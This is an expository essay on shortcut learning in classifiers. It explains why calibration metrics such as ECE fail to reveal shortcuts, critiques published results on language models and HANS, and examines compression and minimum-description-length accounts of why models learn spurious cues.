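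Dividing all the scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the model still gives the same answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) counts this as an advantage, because the adjustment cannot reduce accuracy. But the adjustment also cannot correct a shortcut. A model that chose its answers by the colour of the ground will still do so, and only its confidence in them will change.

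### A shortcut with perfect calibration

Suppose the background matches the label in 90% of the training pictures, with cows on grass and camels on sand. A model that uses only the background predicts "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, always with confidence 0.9. On new pictures from the same source, it is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

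The developer then uses the model in two other places, one where the background matches the label half the time and one where it matches only 10% of the time.

| Background agrees with label | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (training source) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 2.08 |

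The model is the same in all three rows and only the pictures change, so a claim that the model is well calibrated is incomplete without the data source. A developer with data from several environments can look for shortcuts by checking whether calibration holds in each.

The Brier score and log loss fix the base-rate fault but are no better than ECE at detecting the shortcut on the training source. A second model that classifies by the animal's shape, and is right 80% of the time everywhere with confidence 0.8, has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16 in all three places. The background model has a better Brier score on the training source, 0.09, so a developer who chose by Brier score there would pick the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in linear regression, relying on a spurious correlation can reduce a model's error on new data from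 the training source.

The shortcut adds to the model's error once the background stops being informative. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* proves that squared error then splits into two parts. One is the error the model would make if its output were averaged over the spurious feature, and the other is the variation in output that the feature causes. In the 50% case with equal numbers of cows and camels, the model gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 on grass and 0.1 on sand. The average is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. Each output differs from that average by 0.4, which adds 0.4² = 0.16, for a total of 0.41. The split does not apply in the 10% case, because the background is still informative but in the opposite direction.

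Temperature scaling helps less than it appears to from the scores. In the 50% case, a very high temperature brings the confidence close to 0.5 and the ECE close to 0, but the model still gets half the pictures wrong. In the 10% case, the confidence in the chosen answer can't fall below 0.5 at any temperature, so the ECE never falls below 0.40. With the same high temperature, the model would be underconfident by 0.40 on the training source.

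The model's confidence is 0.9 for every picture, so it can't be used to identify the ones that are the problem. This matters for active learning, in which developers save effort by labelling only the examples a model is least confident about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) constructs a two-feature example in which a model that has learned a spurious feature is highly confident across a large region where it is wrong. Active learning based on the model's uncertainty never selects examples from that region for labelling, so the examples that would correct the model stay out of its training data.

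Waterbirds, a standard test in which researchers paste birds onto land or water backgrounds, has nearly the same proportions as the cow example. According to the counts in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), the background matches the type of bird in 4,555 of 4,795 training pictures, or 95%, but in exactly half of the test pictures. A model that used only the background, with confidence 0.95, would have an ECE of 0 on the training source and 0.45 on the test. Real networks usually also learn something about the animal, but some come close to relying on the background alone. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) trained classifiers on several datasets with a planted or known spurious feature. Their overall accuracy on held-out data was high, but in several cases they got less than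 10% right in their worst group.

### Calibration within groups

A stricter standard requires calibration within each group of cases as well as overall. In each group, a fraction *p* of the answers given with confidence *p* must be right, for every *p*. Suppose a model gives every answer with confidence 0.8 and is right about 95 of 100 pasture pictures and 65 of 100 beach pictures. Its overall ECE is 0, but its confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.15 within each group. Narrower bins would not reveal this difference, because all the answers have the same confidence.

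Whether checking calibration by group exposes a shortcut depends on how the analyst groups the pictures. On the training source, the background model correctly classifies 90% of the grass pictures and 90% of the sand pictures, so it passes a check that groups pictures by background. Grouping by both background and animal reveals that the model classifies every cow on grass correctly and every cow on sand incorrectly.

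When examples are grouped by the correct answer, a gap between confidence and accuracy within one class does not by itself indicate a shortcut. A model that always answers "cow" with confidence 0.7 has such a gap for both animals, because it is right about every cow and wrong about every camel, whatever the background. Comparing the same animal on different backgrounds is more informative, since a model that judges by shape would do equally well on both.

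All of this requires someone to have suspected that the background mattered and recorded it. Lane describes a partial solution, the grouping diagram, which splits the cases in each bin into two groups whose accuracies differ as much as possible. It can reveal errors that cancel each other out, even if no one has named the groups beforehand, but it needs access to the input features.

Another approach, multicalibration, adjusts a model until it is approximately calibrated on every group in a chosen collection. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to language models that grade other models' answers, and proves a bound on the grader's bias within any group the developer has named. The bound is looser for rarer groups, and folding also inflates the measured error most in rare groups.

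A model can also lose calibration within groups when the outcome becomes more or less common in one of them. If a model has learned that a disease is more common in one group than in another, but the disease is equally common in both when the model is used, it will overestimate the risk in the first group and underestimate it in the second. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) treats shortcut learning itself as this kind of miscalibration.

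Hiding the group from the model may not solve the problem and can make calibration worse. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) examined a method that makes a model's internal representations similar for two groups, using data where the outcome was more common in one group. The method made the model overconfident about the group with the rarer outcome and underconfident about the other. The paper measured this with a recalibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower for an overconfident one. On Adult, a standard dataset of census records, the slope for the group with the rarer outcome fell from 0.96 to 0.06.

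### Do better-calibrated models use more shortcuts?

The cow example shows only that a model with a low ECE can still rely on a shortcut. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) make the stronger claim that better-calibrated language models rely more on shortcuts. They tested five pretrained models released between 2018 and 2020: BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART. They fine-tuned these models, or trained them further, for eight tasks, including judging film reviews, detecting hate speech and irony, and sorting news by topic.

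Bihani and Rayz identified shortcuts by comparing two lists of words. The first list held the three words that contributed most to each prediction. They found these with integrated gradients, a method that builds up a text from a blank input in small steps and tracks how the prediction changes. The second list held the 5% of words in each dataset that were most strongly associated with each label. They counted a prediction as driven by a shortcut if its most influential words were also on the list for the predicted label. By this measure, shortcuts drove more than half of the predictions for every model on every task.

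They report that BERT and RoBERTa used more shortcuts than DeBERTa and BART but were better calibrated. But averages of their own results over the eight tasks don't fit this description.

| Model | Predictions driven by shortcuts | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4% | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa | 82.8% | 0.21 |
| ALBERT | 82.2% | 0.19 |
| RoBERTa | 80.4% | 0.17 |
| BART | 79.6% | 0.20 |

RoBERTa has the best calibration and the second-lowest use of shortcuts, and DeBERTa has the worst calibration and the second-highest use. If anything, this slightly favours the opposite claim, but five models that differ by less than five percentage points are not enough evidence to settle the question. Results on individual tasks are mixed. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, BERT used the most shortcuts and had the lowest ECE, as the claim predicts. On classifying questions, it again used the most shortcuts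 but had by far the highest ECE, 0.39, compared with 0.02 to 0.11 for the others.

Calibration varies much more between tasks than between models. Shortcut words drove about 95% of predictions on news topics and 94% on hate speech, but the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.01 for news and 0.42 for hate speech. Models that rely heavily on shortcut words can evidently be well or poorly calibrated.

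One problem with Bihani and Rayz's measure is that it finds words that are both influential and associated with a label, and these can be good evidence as well as shortcuts. Their own example of a shortcut is the word "awesome" in a positive review. A model that relies on it will misread sarcasm, but the word is still evidence that a review is positive, and would be in reviews from another website too. They also acknowledge that "President" and "Minister" can be genuine cues to world news.

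*UNMASK* (2026) uses a more direct test. It takes training examples in which a suspected cue suggests the wrong label, and checks whether the model predicts that label more often on them than on examples without the cue. A model that relied on both the word "awesome" and the rest of the sentence would do better on this test than one that relied only on the word.

Some of the ECE figures are also hard to believe. On film reviews, all five models have an ECE between 0.44 and 0.47, although their accuracy, calculated from the same table, is between 0.90 and 0.95. With two possible answers, confidence in the chosen one cannot be below 0.5, so models this accurate could only have such a high ECE if their confidence were close to 0.5 on nearly every answer. That is unusual for fine-tuned models.

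A possible explanation is that the calculation used the probability of one fixed class, such as "positive", instead of the probability of the class the model chose. A model that was correctly confident a review was negative would then seem to have a confidence near 0 and an accuracy near 1, and a balanced set of reviews would give an ECE a little under 0.5. The table is not enough to confirm this, but the four two-class tasks have the four highest average ECEs. On the other four tasks, BERT has both the highest use of shortcuts and the worst average calibration, which is the opposite of the claim.

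Contrary to what Bihani and Rayz write, ECE penalises answers that are right but underconfident, unless overconfident answers in the same bin cancel them out. Clef-27B's score on the emergency patients illustrates this penalty.

### Newer models on a test for shortcuts

Delaunay's more recent experiments test each model on both ordinary questions and questions designed to defeat a shortcut. Both kinds ask whether a second sentence follows from a first. The ordinary questions come from the e-SNLI dataset. The others come from HANS, where the second sentence reuses words from the first whether or not it follows. For example, "the judge near the lawyer slept" contains the words "the lawyer slept" but doesn't imply that the lawyer slept. A model that treats shared words as proof will be right on the half of HANS where the second sentence does follow, and wrong on the rest.

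The table includes Gemma4-8B, an ordinary language model that Delaunay asked to write out its probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy, e-SNLI | ECE, e-SNLI | Accuracy, HANS | ECE, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimble-9B | 0.937 | 0.024 | 0.893 | 0.087 |
| Tev1-4B | 0.933 | 0.029 | 0.933 | 0.030 |
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.863 | 0.037 | 0.663 | 0.213 |
| Gemma4-8B | 0.853 | 0.045 | 0.540 | 0.378 |
| Clef-27B | 0.927 | 0.049 | 0.940 | 0.032 |
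| Clef-Flash-9B | 0.883 | 0.069 | 0.923 | 0.075 |

The models are listed in order of their ECE on ordinary questions, which does not predict how they do on HANS. Tev1-0.8B and Gemma4-8B looked well calibrated on e-SNLI, but on HANS they lost much of their accuracy and became heavily overconfident. Clef-Flash-9B had the worst ECE of the six on e-SNLI and held up well on HANS. The results support neither the idea that good calibration indicates a sound rule nor Bihani and Rayz's claim that it indicates a shortcut.

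Accuracy on ordinary questions was a better guide, since the two models that failed on HANS were also the two least accurate on e-SNLI, though Clef-Flash-9B was only slightly more accurate. With 300 questions in each set, and 150 for Clef-27B and Gemma4-8B, an ECE of about 0.03 is hard to distinguish from perfect calibration. The five decision models are also not fully independent cases, because their base models all come from the Qwen3.5 family.

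The four larger decision models, with between 4 and 27 billion parameters, scored at least 89% on HANS. This shortcut therefore seems to be mostly a problem for the smallest decision model, although Gemma4-8B did little better than chance when it wrote out its probabilities. When Delaunay read the probabilities directly from Gemma4-8B's output scores, it scored 81% on HANS with an ECE of 0.144, but did much worse on e-SNLI, with 69% accuracy and an ECE of 0.286. The method used to get answers and confidence from a model can therefore affect the results as much as the choice of model.

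Delaunay then applied temperature scaling to Tev1-0.8B, using part of HANS to choose the temperature and the rest to test it. The ECE fell from 0.213 to 0.042, close to the model's ECE on ordinary questions. The Brier score improved only from 0.26 to 0.21; a model that always answered with confidence 0.5 would score 0.25. Accuracy stayed at 66.3%.

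## The view that shortcuts are a failure to compress

Adjusting a model's confidence does not remove a shortcut, so a developer has to ask why the model learned it. One explanation is that the model compressed its training data too little.

The usual example of good compression is Johannes Kepler's three laws, which summarize two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets. Anyone with the laws and a few numbers for each planet can work out the rest of its path. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) uses Kepler to introduce a tradition in information theory and machine learning that equates understanding with compression, or, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin put it, "comprehension is compression".

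On this view, a learner that recognises cows by the grass they stand on, but still gets the training pictures of cows on sand right, must have stored those pictures as exceptions. A rule about the animal's shape would cover both cases, so the learner has kept a collection of local regularities where one shorter description would do. More pressure to compress should therefore push it towards the real rule.

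### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the data and stops. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a low complexity, because a program can print "01" half a million times. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain the results. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. That amount hardly matters for a million digits, but it can exceed the size of a dataset of 40 labels.

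No program can calculate this number for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program, the "meter", could. A programmer could use it in a search program that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The search program needs only the meter and a few extra lines, so it might be 11,000 bits long. Yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the meter cannot exist.

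The complexity of the data is at most the length of any program that prints them. But there is no general method for proving that a shorter program doesn't exist. Researchers can therefore show that one description is shorter than another, but they usually can't show that a learner has found the shortest.

### The two-part code

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, avoids this problem by comparing only models from a set agreed in advance, with an agreed way of writing each one down. It prefers the model *M* that gives the data *D* the shortest total description:

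*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*)

A two-part code states the model in *L*(*M*) bits and then, using the model, states the data in *L*(*D* | *M*) bits. Encoding an outcome to which the model assigned probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so *L*(*D* | *M*) is the model's total log loss over all the examples, in bits.

Suppose the developer has 20 photographs, and cows and camels are equally common. Listing the labels takes one bit each, or 20 bits. She could instead name a feature that matches every label. Picking one feature out of a million takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, and the labels then need no more bits. The two descriptions are about the same length, so using the feature doesn't compress the labels.

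If the feature matches 40 labels, naming it still takes 20 bits, which is 20 fewer than listing the labels. There are 2⁴⁰ possible sets of 40 labels and only about 2²⁰ descriptions of 20 bits, so at most about one set in a million can be shortened this much. The match is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, as a direct count of chance fits also shows.

More elaborate rules take more bits to state. Naming a pair of features takes about 39 bits, so a two-feature rule that fits all 40 labels saves only about one bit. A three-feature rule takes 57 bits, which is longer than the list of labels. Exceptions also add to the length. If a single-feature rule mislabels two of the 40 examples, stating how many exceptions there are and which ones takes about 15 bits, and the saving falls from 20 bits to 5.

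The two-part code therefore guards well against coincidences, but not against the grass rule. In a thousand photographs where the background matches the label 90% of the time, the labels take about 469 bits once the background is known. Naming the feature takes another 20 bits, for a total of 489 instead of the 1,000 needed without the rule. Such a large saving correctly indicates that the correlation is not a coincidence. A rule about the animal's shape might save even more, depending on how long it takes to state and how many photographs it has to cover.

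### What a short rule guarantees

In 1987 Anselm Blumer and three colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a short rule that fits the examples will also work on new ones. The simplest version of the theorem depends on counting. Suppose a learner chooses from *H* rules that were fixed before it saw any data. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time fits *m* independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The probability that any bad rule on the list fits them all is at most *H* times that, which is no more than δ if

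*m* ≥ (1/ε) × (ln *H* + ln(1/δ))

For a million features, with ε at 5% and δ at 1%, this gives 369 examples. If a feature matches that many labels without a mistake, the developer can be 99% sure that it is wrong on at most 5% of new photographs. Each extra bit in the description of a rule doubles the number of possible rules and adds about 14 examples to the requirement.

The full theorem concerns "Occam algorithms", which find a rule that fits every example and stays within a size limit. If the true rule has size *s* and each of the *m* examples has length *n*, the limit is (*ns*)^α × *m*^β, where α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1. The rule may therefore grow with the number of examples, but less than proportionally. A table that stores every example grows in proportion to that number, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

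In 1990 Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved the converse for many types of rule, including Boolean formulas and decision lists. If a class of these rules can be learned from examples, some Occam algorithm can learn it. Learning and compressing therefore go together for these classes, which gives the view strong mathematical support.

The guarantee holds only if the examples are drawn independently from one source and the new cases come from that same source. The true rule must also be of the kind the theorem covers, and the learner's rule must fit every example, although later versions allow some errors in the data. If every cow in the training pictures stood on grass and every camel on sand, the theorem would guarantee a rule that identifies cows by the grass, but only for more photographs from the same places.

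The proof also depends on short rules being few, whether or not they are simple in any other sense. A list of a million convoluted rules would have the same guarantee as a list of a million simple ones, as long as it were fixed in advance.

### Memorisation as zero compression

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses description length to distinguish memorising from understanding. Memorisation is the limit of zero compression, where the model's description length grows with the number of training examples instead of with the complexity of the pattern behind them. For example, a table of sums for all pairs of numbers below 100 takes about 76,000 bits, and one for all pairs below 1,000 takes about 11 million, while a program that adds column by column is the same length in both cases.

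Most systems fall somewhere between a table and a rule. Freeborn trained a network with 697 adjustable values on 262,144 points around a curved surface generated from a one-line formula. The network approximated the surface with many flat pieces joined at their edges. It is much smaller than the data, but the formula is shorter still. The formula also includes a wave that repeats forever, whereas a network made of a limited number of flat pieces must eventually continue in a straight line, so it will fail far enough outside its training range.

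Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often have a "fractured understanding", in which competence is spread over locally reliable fragments instead of coming from a few reusable principles. This is close to the view that shortcuts result from too little compression, though he considers compression necessary but not sufficient for understanding. He acknowledges in a footnote that a model that relies on a shortcut also compresses its training data, but says it "compresses noise rather than signal".

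An unstable correlation should not be called noise. Freeborn defines signal as the regularities that persist across datasets from the same system, which would include the link between cows and grass. He excludes the grass rule with a different test, which requires a model's predictions to stay roughly the same when someone changes irrelevant features, such as the background. He accepts that which features are irrelevant depends on the user's interests. The test is sensible, but it relies on a person's knowledge of the task, which compression does not supply.

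### Models that cannot represent the shortcut

A designer can also limit what a model is able to learn. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) compares a restrictive architecture to a fence, and ordinary regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, to a leash. His example of a fence is a model of how a drug moves through the body. Chemistry fixes its equations, so the model cannot fit quirks in the recorded dose times. He contrasts this with COVID-19 diagnostic tools, some of which learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-rays.

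Lukas argues that simple models are better where data are scarce and the rules change, as in medicine and finance, and that complex ones are better where the rules are stable. He scored 15 fields on five indicators, such as stability over time and the quality of the labels. In 13 of the fields, the scores matched the type of model that had done better. In one of the exceptions, predicting readmission to psychiatric hospitals, the complex model had the better test score but relied on medication times linked to nurses' shift changes.

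He describes this comparison as exploratory, and its definition of "better" favours simple models. In fields with changing rules, the winner is the model whose performance drops less, even if it remains less accurate. One test used records of 68,546 intensive care stays to predict which patients would die. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A neural network fell from 0.954 on its training period to 0.740 in its worst later period. A simple model with features chosen by experts was far more stable and ended slightly above where it started, but its lowest score was 0.716, below the network's worst.

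Lukas also ran a simulation in which larger models were less robust. But he enlarged the models by giving them access to spurious features, so the result is weak evidence about complexity itself. In the intensive-care test, too, experts had chosen which features the simple model could use. Restricting features this way works when the designer already knows which patterns to exclude.

### Learning rates, pruning and robustness

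The most direct evidence linking compression to robustness comes from *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). They trained networks on data with a known shortcut and varied the learning rate, which sets how far a network's adjustable values move at each training step. In most cases, they continued training until the networks got every training example right.

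In one dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its label in 97.5% of the training images. In another, each image contained a dim digit that determined the label and a brighter one that usually agreed with it. A third contained stars and moons whose position matched their shape 90% of the time, and a fourth contained photographs of celebrities. The measure of robustness was accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label or, for the celebrities, accuracy in the group where it was lowest.

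They measured compressibility by pruning 10% of a network's units, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaging the share of its accuracy that remained. A score of 1 means that pruning did not reduce accuracy. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the learning rates.

| Data | Network | Accuracy without the shortcut | Pruning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars and moons | Fully connected | 74.3–81.2% | 0.95–0.97 |
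| Coloured digits | ResNet18 | 68.3–91.5% | 0.25–0.77 |
| Two digits | ResNet50 | 42.0–95.7% | 0.23–0.50 |
| Two digits | Fully connected | 69.3–72.5% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Celebrities | Swin Transformer | 40.9–48.2% | 0.34–0.61 |

Both measures generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. Higher rates also made networks trained on ordinary image collections depend less on backgrounds and textures.

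The networks trained at low learning rates fit the view well. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that these networks keep the shortcut and memorise the examples that contradict it. About 1,500 of the 60,000 coloured digits are such examples, and listing them with their correct labels would take about 15,000 bits. A rule based on the digit's shape therefore gives a shorter total description if it takes less than 15,000 bits more to state than the colour rule, but no one has measured this difference.

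The results do not show that compression causes the robustness, and Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation that does not involve compression. Networks usually learn the simple shortcut first. Large steps then quickly increase the network's confidence, including in its wrong answers on the few examples that contradict the shortcut. Training minimises log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily, so these examples come to dominate the updates.

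As a network becomes more confident in a shortcut, the few examples where the shortcut fails can come to account for most of the loss. Suppose there are two possible answers, the shortcut fails on 2.5% of examples, and the network always follows it. At a confidence of 0.9, the examples where it fails account for 36% of the total loss. At 0.99, they account for 92%. Overconfidence during training can therefore help a network abandon a shortcut, if some training examples contradict it. In line with this explanation, accuracy without the shortcut correlated strongly with these examples' peak share of the loss during training.

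Other results show that robustness and compressibility do not always go together. Two methods separated them. One averages the weights of several trained networks into a "model soup". The other, ASAM, is a training method that looks for solutions that small changes to the weights do not disturb. On the coloured digits, ASAM reached 91.0% accuracy with pruning scores of at most 0.52, while raising the learning rate produced 92.2% accuracy and scores up to 0.80. On images that paired a digit with a photograph of an object, ASAM gave higher pruning scores than raising the learning rate did (up to 0.77, compared with 0.69) but lower accuracy (at most 34.1%, compared with 47.5%).

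Results from the two networks trained on pairs of digits support the same conclusion. The fully connected network lost almost nothing from pruning but was much less robust than the best ResNet50, though comparing pruning scores between such different designs is risky.

L1 regularisation gives the view better support. It directly favours simpler networks by pushing weights towards zero. On the coloured digits, accuracy ranged from 72.9% to 90.3% across the strengths tested, and pruning scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.86. These ranges do not show whether the best accuracy and the best pruning score came from the same strength. Pruning scores also don't measure description length, because a network with few units can still need many bits to describe. The experiments are good evidence that large learning rates help against shortcuts, but much weaker evidence that compression is the reason.

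### Kepler and the stenographer

Even an excellent compression may capture the wrong thing. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand, with short symbols for recurring terms. The catalogue becomes much shorter, but the stenographer has learned about Brahe's notation, not about the planets. The shorthand might work for another catalogue in the same notation, but it can't predict where Venus will be next week. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because very different structures can compress the same records, so knowing that someone has compressed the data isn't enough to know what they have understood.

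A defender of the view could answer that the stenographer stopped too early. The shorthand does not use the regularities in the planets' motion, so combining it with Kepler's laws would give a shorter description than either alone. This is a fair reply about the catalogue, since both regularities are in the data. But the shortest description then includes every regularity that saves more bits than it takes to describe, so length alone does not distinguish regularities in the planets' motion from those in the notation.

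The usefulness of a compression also depends on the task, as an example from logic shows. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other standard connectives using only the Sheffer stroke, written ↑, which means "not both". This reduces the basic connectives to one, but "*A* or *B*" becomes (*A* ↑ *A*) ↑ (*B* ↑ *B*). In a two-part code, the model gets shorter and the encoded data get longer. That makes the notation a poor choice for everyday reasoning, but the discovery that one connective is enough is an insight for someone studying logic itself.

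Queloz and Beckmann therefore treat compression as a result of understanding and not as the same thing. On their account, to understand something is to have a mental model of its relations that makes new data predictable. The quantity such a model should minimise is

*L*(future data | *M*) + λ*L*(*M*)

where λ sets how much simplicity counts. Future data are not available, so a learner has to use past data in their place, and it may then rely on superficial correlations that hold only in the past. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a higher λ helps to prevent this. It does help against coincidences that take many bits to describe. But if the colour of the ground is easier to describe than the shape of a cow, a higher λ makes the shortcut more attractive.

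### Compressing the tasks to come

If future data are what matter, a learner should try to compress the process that produces its tasks, including tasks it has not yet seen. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. Participants built black-and-white patterns on a 10-by-10 grid from a few basic shapes and seven operations, such as adding, overlapping and reflecting. They could save anything they made as a "helper" and use it in later patterns.

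The researchers scored a helper by multiplying its size by the number of solutions that contain it, which is roughly the number of steps it saves. Suppose a solution has seven elements, and five of them form a component that will also appear in the solutions to the next three patterns. After the first pattern, the whole solution scores 7 and the component scores 5, so a learner that compresses only past tasks would save the whole solution. By the fourth pattern, the component scores 20, while the whole solution still scores 7.

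Two experiments had 30 participants each. In the first, each of 14 patterns extended an earlier one, so compressing past solutions was a good strategy. In the second, 16 patterns came in groups of four. Each group applied the same four combinations of operations to a hidden component, and no pattern in a group was a shortcut to another. A learner that noticed this could predict which parts would be useful again.

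The researchers compared people with a program that chose helpers by how well they compressed past solutions, and with the language model GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting. They measured how well each set of helpers compressed the solutions to the whole series. In the first experiment, people and the program came close to the best helpers that could be chosen with hindsight. In the second, people again came close, and did better than both the program and the language model. Their solutions took 4.5 steps on average, compared with 9.6 for solutions built from the basic shapes alone.

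This is reasonable evidence that people do more than compress what they have seen, but it doesn't establish how they do it. The researchers pooled the participants' helpers and kept the most common ones, which removes individual mistakes, so the result describes a group better than it describes any one person. Participants may also have made no predictions and just preferred components that looked natural. The language model was meant to account for such preferences, but it may not represent human vision well.

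Hernandez Cano and colleagues' formula averages a helper's score over the solutions the learner expects to need. It does not specify where those expectations come from, and the researchers did not build a program that compresses future tasks. In the second experiment, people could form their expectations from the repeated groups of four. A classifier trained on photographs from one set of farms has no comparable sequence from which to learn that its next pictures will come from a beach.

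## The view that shortcuts are compression working on too little data

A learner can also end up with a shortcut while compressing its training data as well as possible. If there are few photographs, a rule about the ground may give the shortest description of their labels, because a rule about the animal's shape takes more bits to state than it saves. The learner then needs more examples, and extra pressure to compress would not help. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) work out this view by treating a neural network as an ideal compressor that always picks the model with the shortest two-part code, and calculating how that choice changes as the data grow.

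### Why the cheapest model changes

In a two-part code, a model *p* takes *L*(*p*) bits and each label −log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*) bits, where *x* is the photograph and *y* the label. For *N* examples from one source, the expected total is

*L*(*p*) + *N* × (*H* + *D*(*p*))

Here *H* is the entropy of the labels, the average number of bits per label that even a perfect model would need because the labels are partly unpredictable. *D*(*p*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits per label that the model wastes because its probabilities differ from the true ones. *H* is the same for every model, so it does not affect the choice, and the learner in effect minimises

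*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

The first term is a fixed cost and the second grows with every example. A crude model with a short description is therefore cheapest when examples are few, and a more accurate one becomes cheapest once its savings on the labels have paid for its longer description. If model 2 is longer but more accurate than model 1, it takes over at

*N* = (*L*₂ − *L*₁) / (*D*₁ − *D*₂)

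Suppose the cow classifier could use any of three models. The shortcut model uses the colour of the ground, takes 100 bits to state and wastes 0.25 bits per label. The robust model uses the animal's shape, takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.05 bits per label. The environment-reading model also works out which farm each photograph came from, takes 11,100 bits and wastes nothing. If the labels contain no randomness, a calibrated rule that wastes 0.25 bits per label is right about 96% of the time, and one that wastes 0.05 bits is right about 99.4% of the time. The table gives the total number of bits for each model.

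| Examples | Shortcut | Robust | Environment-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 | 1,150 | 11,100 |
| 5,000 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 11,100 |
| 50,000 | 12,600 | 3,600 | 11,100 |
| 200,000 | 50,100 | 11,100 | 11,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,100 | 51,100 | 11,100 |

Of the three models, the shortcut gives the shortest description of the data up to 5,000 examples, the robust model from 5,000 to 200,000, and the environment-reading model after that. With fewer than about 133 examples, simply listing the labels, which takes one bit per label, is shorter than using any of the three. Marty and colleagues therefore regard memorising as the rational choice when data are very scarce.

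### The two edges of the robust range

The robust model takes 1,000 more bits to state than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per label, so it gives a shorter total description only after 5,000 labels. The link between cows and grass in the training source is just as strong after that point as before, but the bits needed to correct the shortcut's mistakes have accumulated. More photographs from the same farms can therefore move a learner off an unstable correlation without weakening that correlation.

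A developer can lower this threshold by making the shortcut less accurate, for instance by adding photographs from more varied places. If the shortcut wasted 0.55 bits per label instead of 0.25, the robust model would start to compress the data better at 2,000 examples. The calculation requires the robust model to be more accurate than the shortcut on the training source. Otherwise, the shortcut compresses better at any amount of data.

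The upper edge exists because the robust model ignores some information that is useful on the training source. In some photographs a fence hides half the animal, and its shape leaves room for doubt. A model that recognises the farm by its fence can improve its guess if that farm keeps mostly cows. The most accurate model possible combines what the picture suggests about the environment *e* with what each environment implies about the label:

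*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*) × *p*(*e* | *x*)

The sum runs over all the environments in the training data. In the example, this model takes 10,000 more bits to state than the robust one but saves 0.05 bits per label, so its total description is shorter beyond 200,000 examples. It may then fail on a farm it has never seen. The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals by a metal token used information of this kind, although no one has shown that a large training set was the reason.

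With more data, a model can thus return to relying on unreliable cues, now more complex than the original shortcut. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a model, because the complex cues still take more bits to describe than they save. This advice is hard to follow because choosing the right amount of data requires knowing which cues are unreliable and how many bits they take to describe. A developer who knew that much could probably remove the cues from the data.

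There may also be no robust range. If the environment-reading model took only 1,200 bits to state, it would overtake the shortcut at 4,400 examples, before the robust model needed fewer total bits than either.

### Measuring description length by prediction

To test these predictions, Marty and colleagues needed the description length of a trained network. Writing down all its weights would give a huge number that reflects the network's size more than what it has learned. They instead used prequential (short for "predictive sequential") coding, which the statistician A. P. Dawid developed in 1984.

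Suppose Alice has a set of labelled photographs, and Bob has the same photographs without the labels. Both start with the same untrained network and training procedure. Alice encodes the first label using the untrained network's prediction, which takes about one bit if there are two equally likely answers. Both then train the network on that label, and Alice uses the improved network to encode the next one. As the predictions get better, the labels take fewer bits to send. At the end, Bob has all the labels and can train the same final network as Alice without receiving any of its weights.

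The total cost is the sum of −log₂ *pᵢ*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the network trained on all the labels before the *i*th. Some of those bits describe the labels and the rest, in effect, describe the network. To separate them, Marty and colleagues subtract what the labels would have cost with the final network, *p*_N:

*L*(*p*_N) ≈ Σ [−log₂ *pᵢ*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*) + log₂ *p*_N(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)]

For example, suppose the labels take an average of 1 bit each to encode for the first 100 photographs, 0.5 bits for the next 400 and 0.2 bits for the next 1,500, and the final network needs 0.1 bits per label. The excess is 90 + 160 + 150, so the network's description length is about 400 bits. On a graph of bits per label against number of examples, this is the area between the learning curve and its final level. By this measure, a model is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

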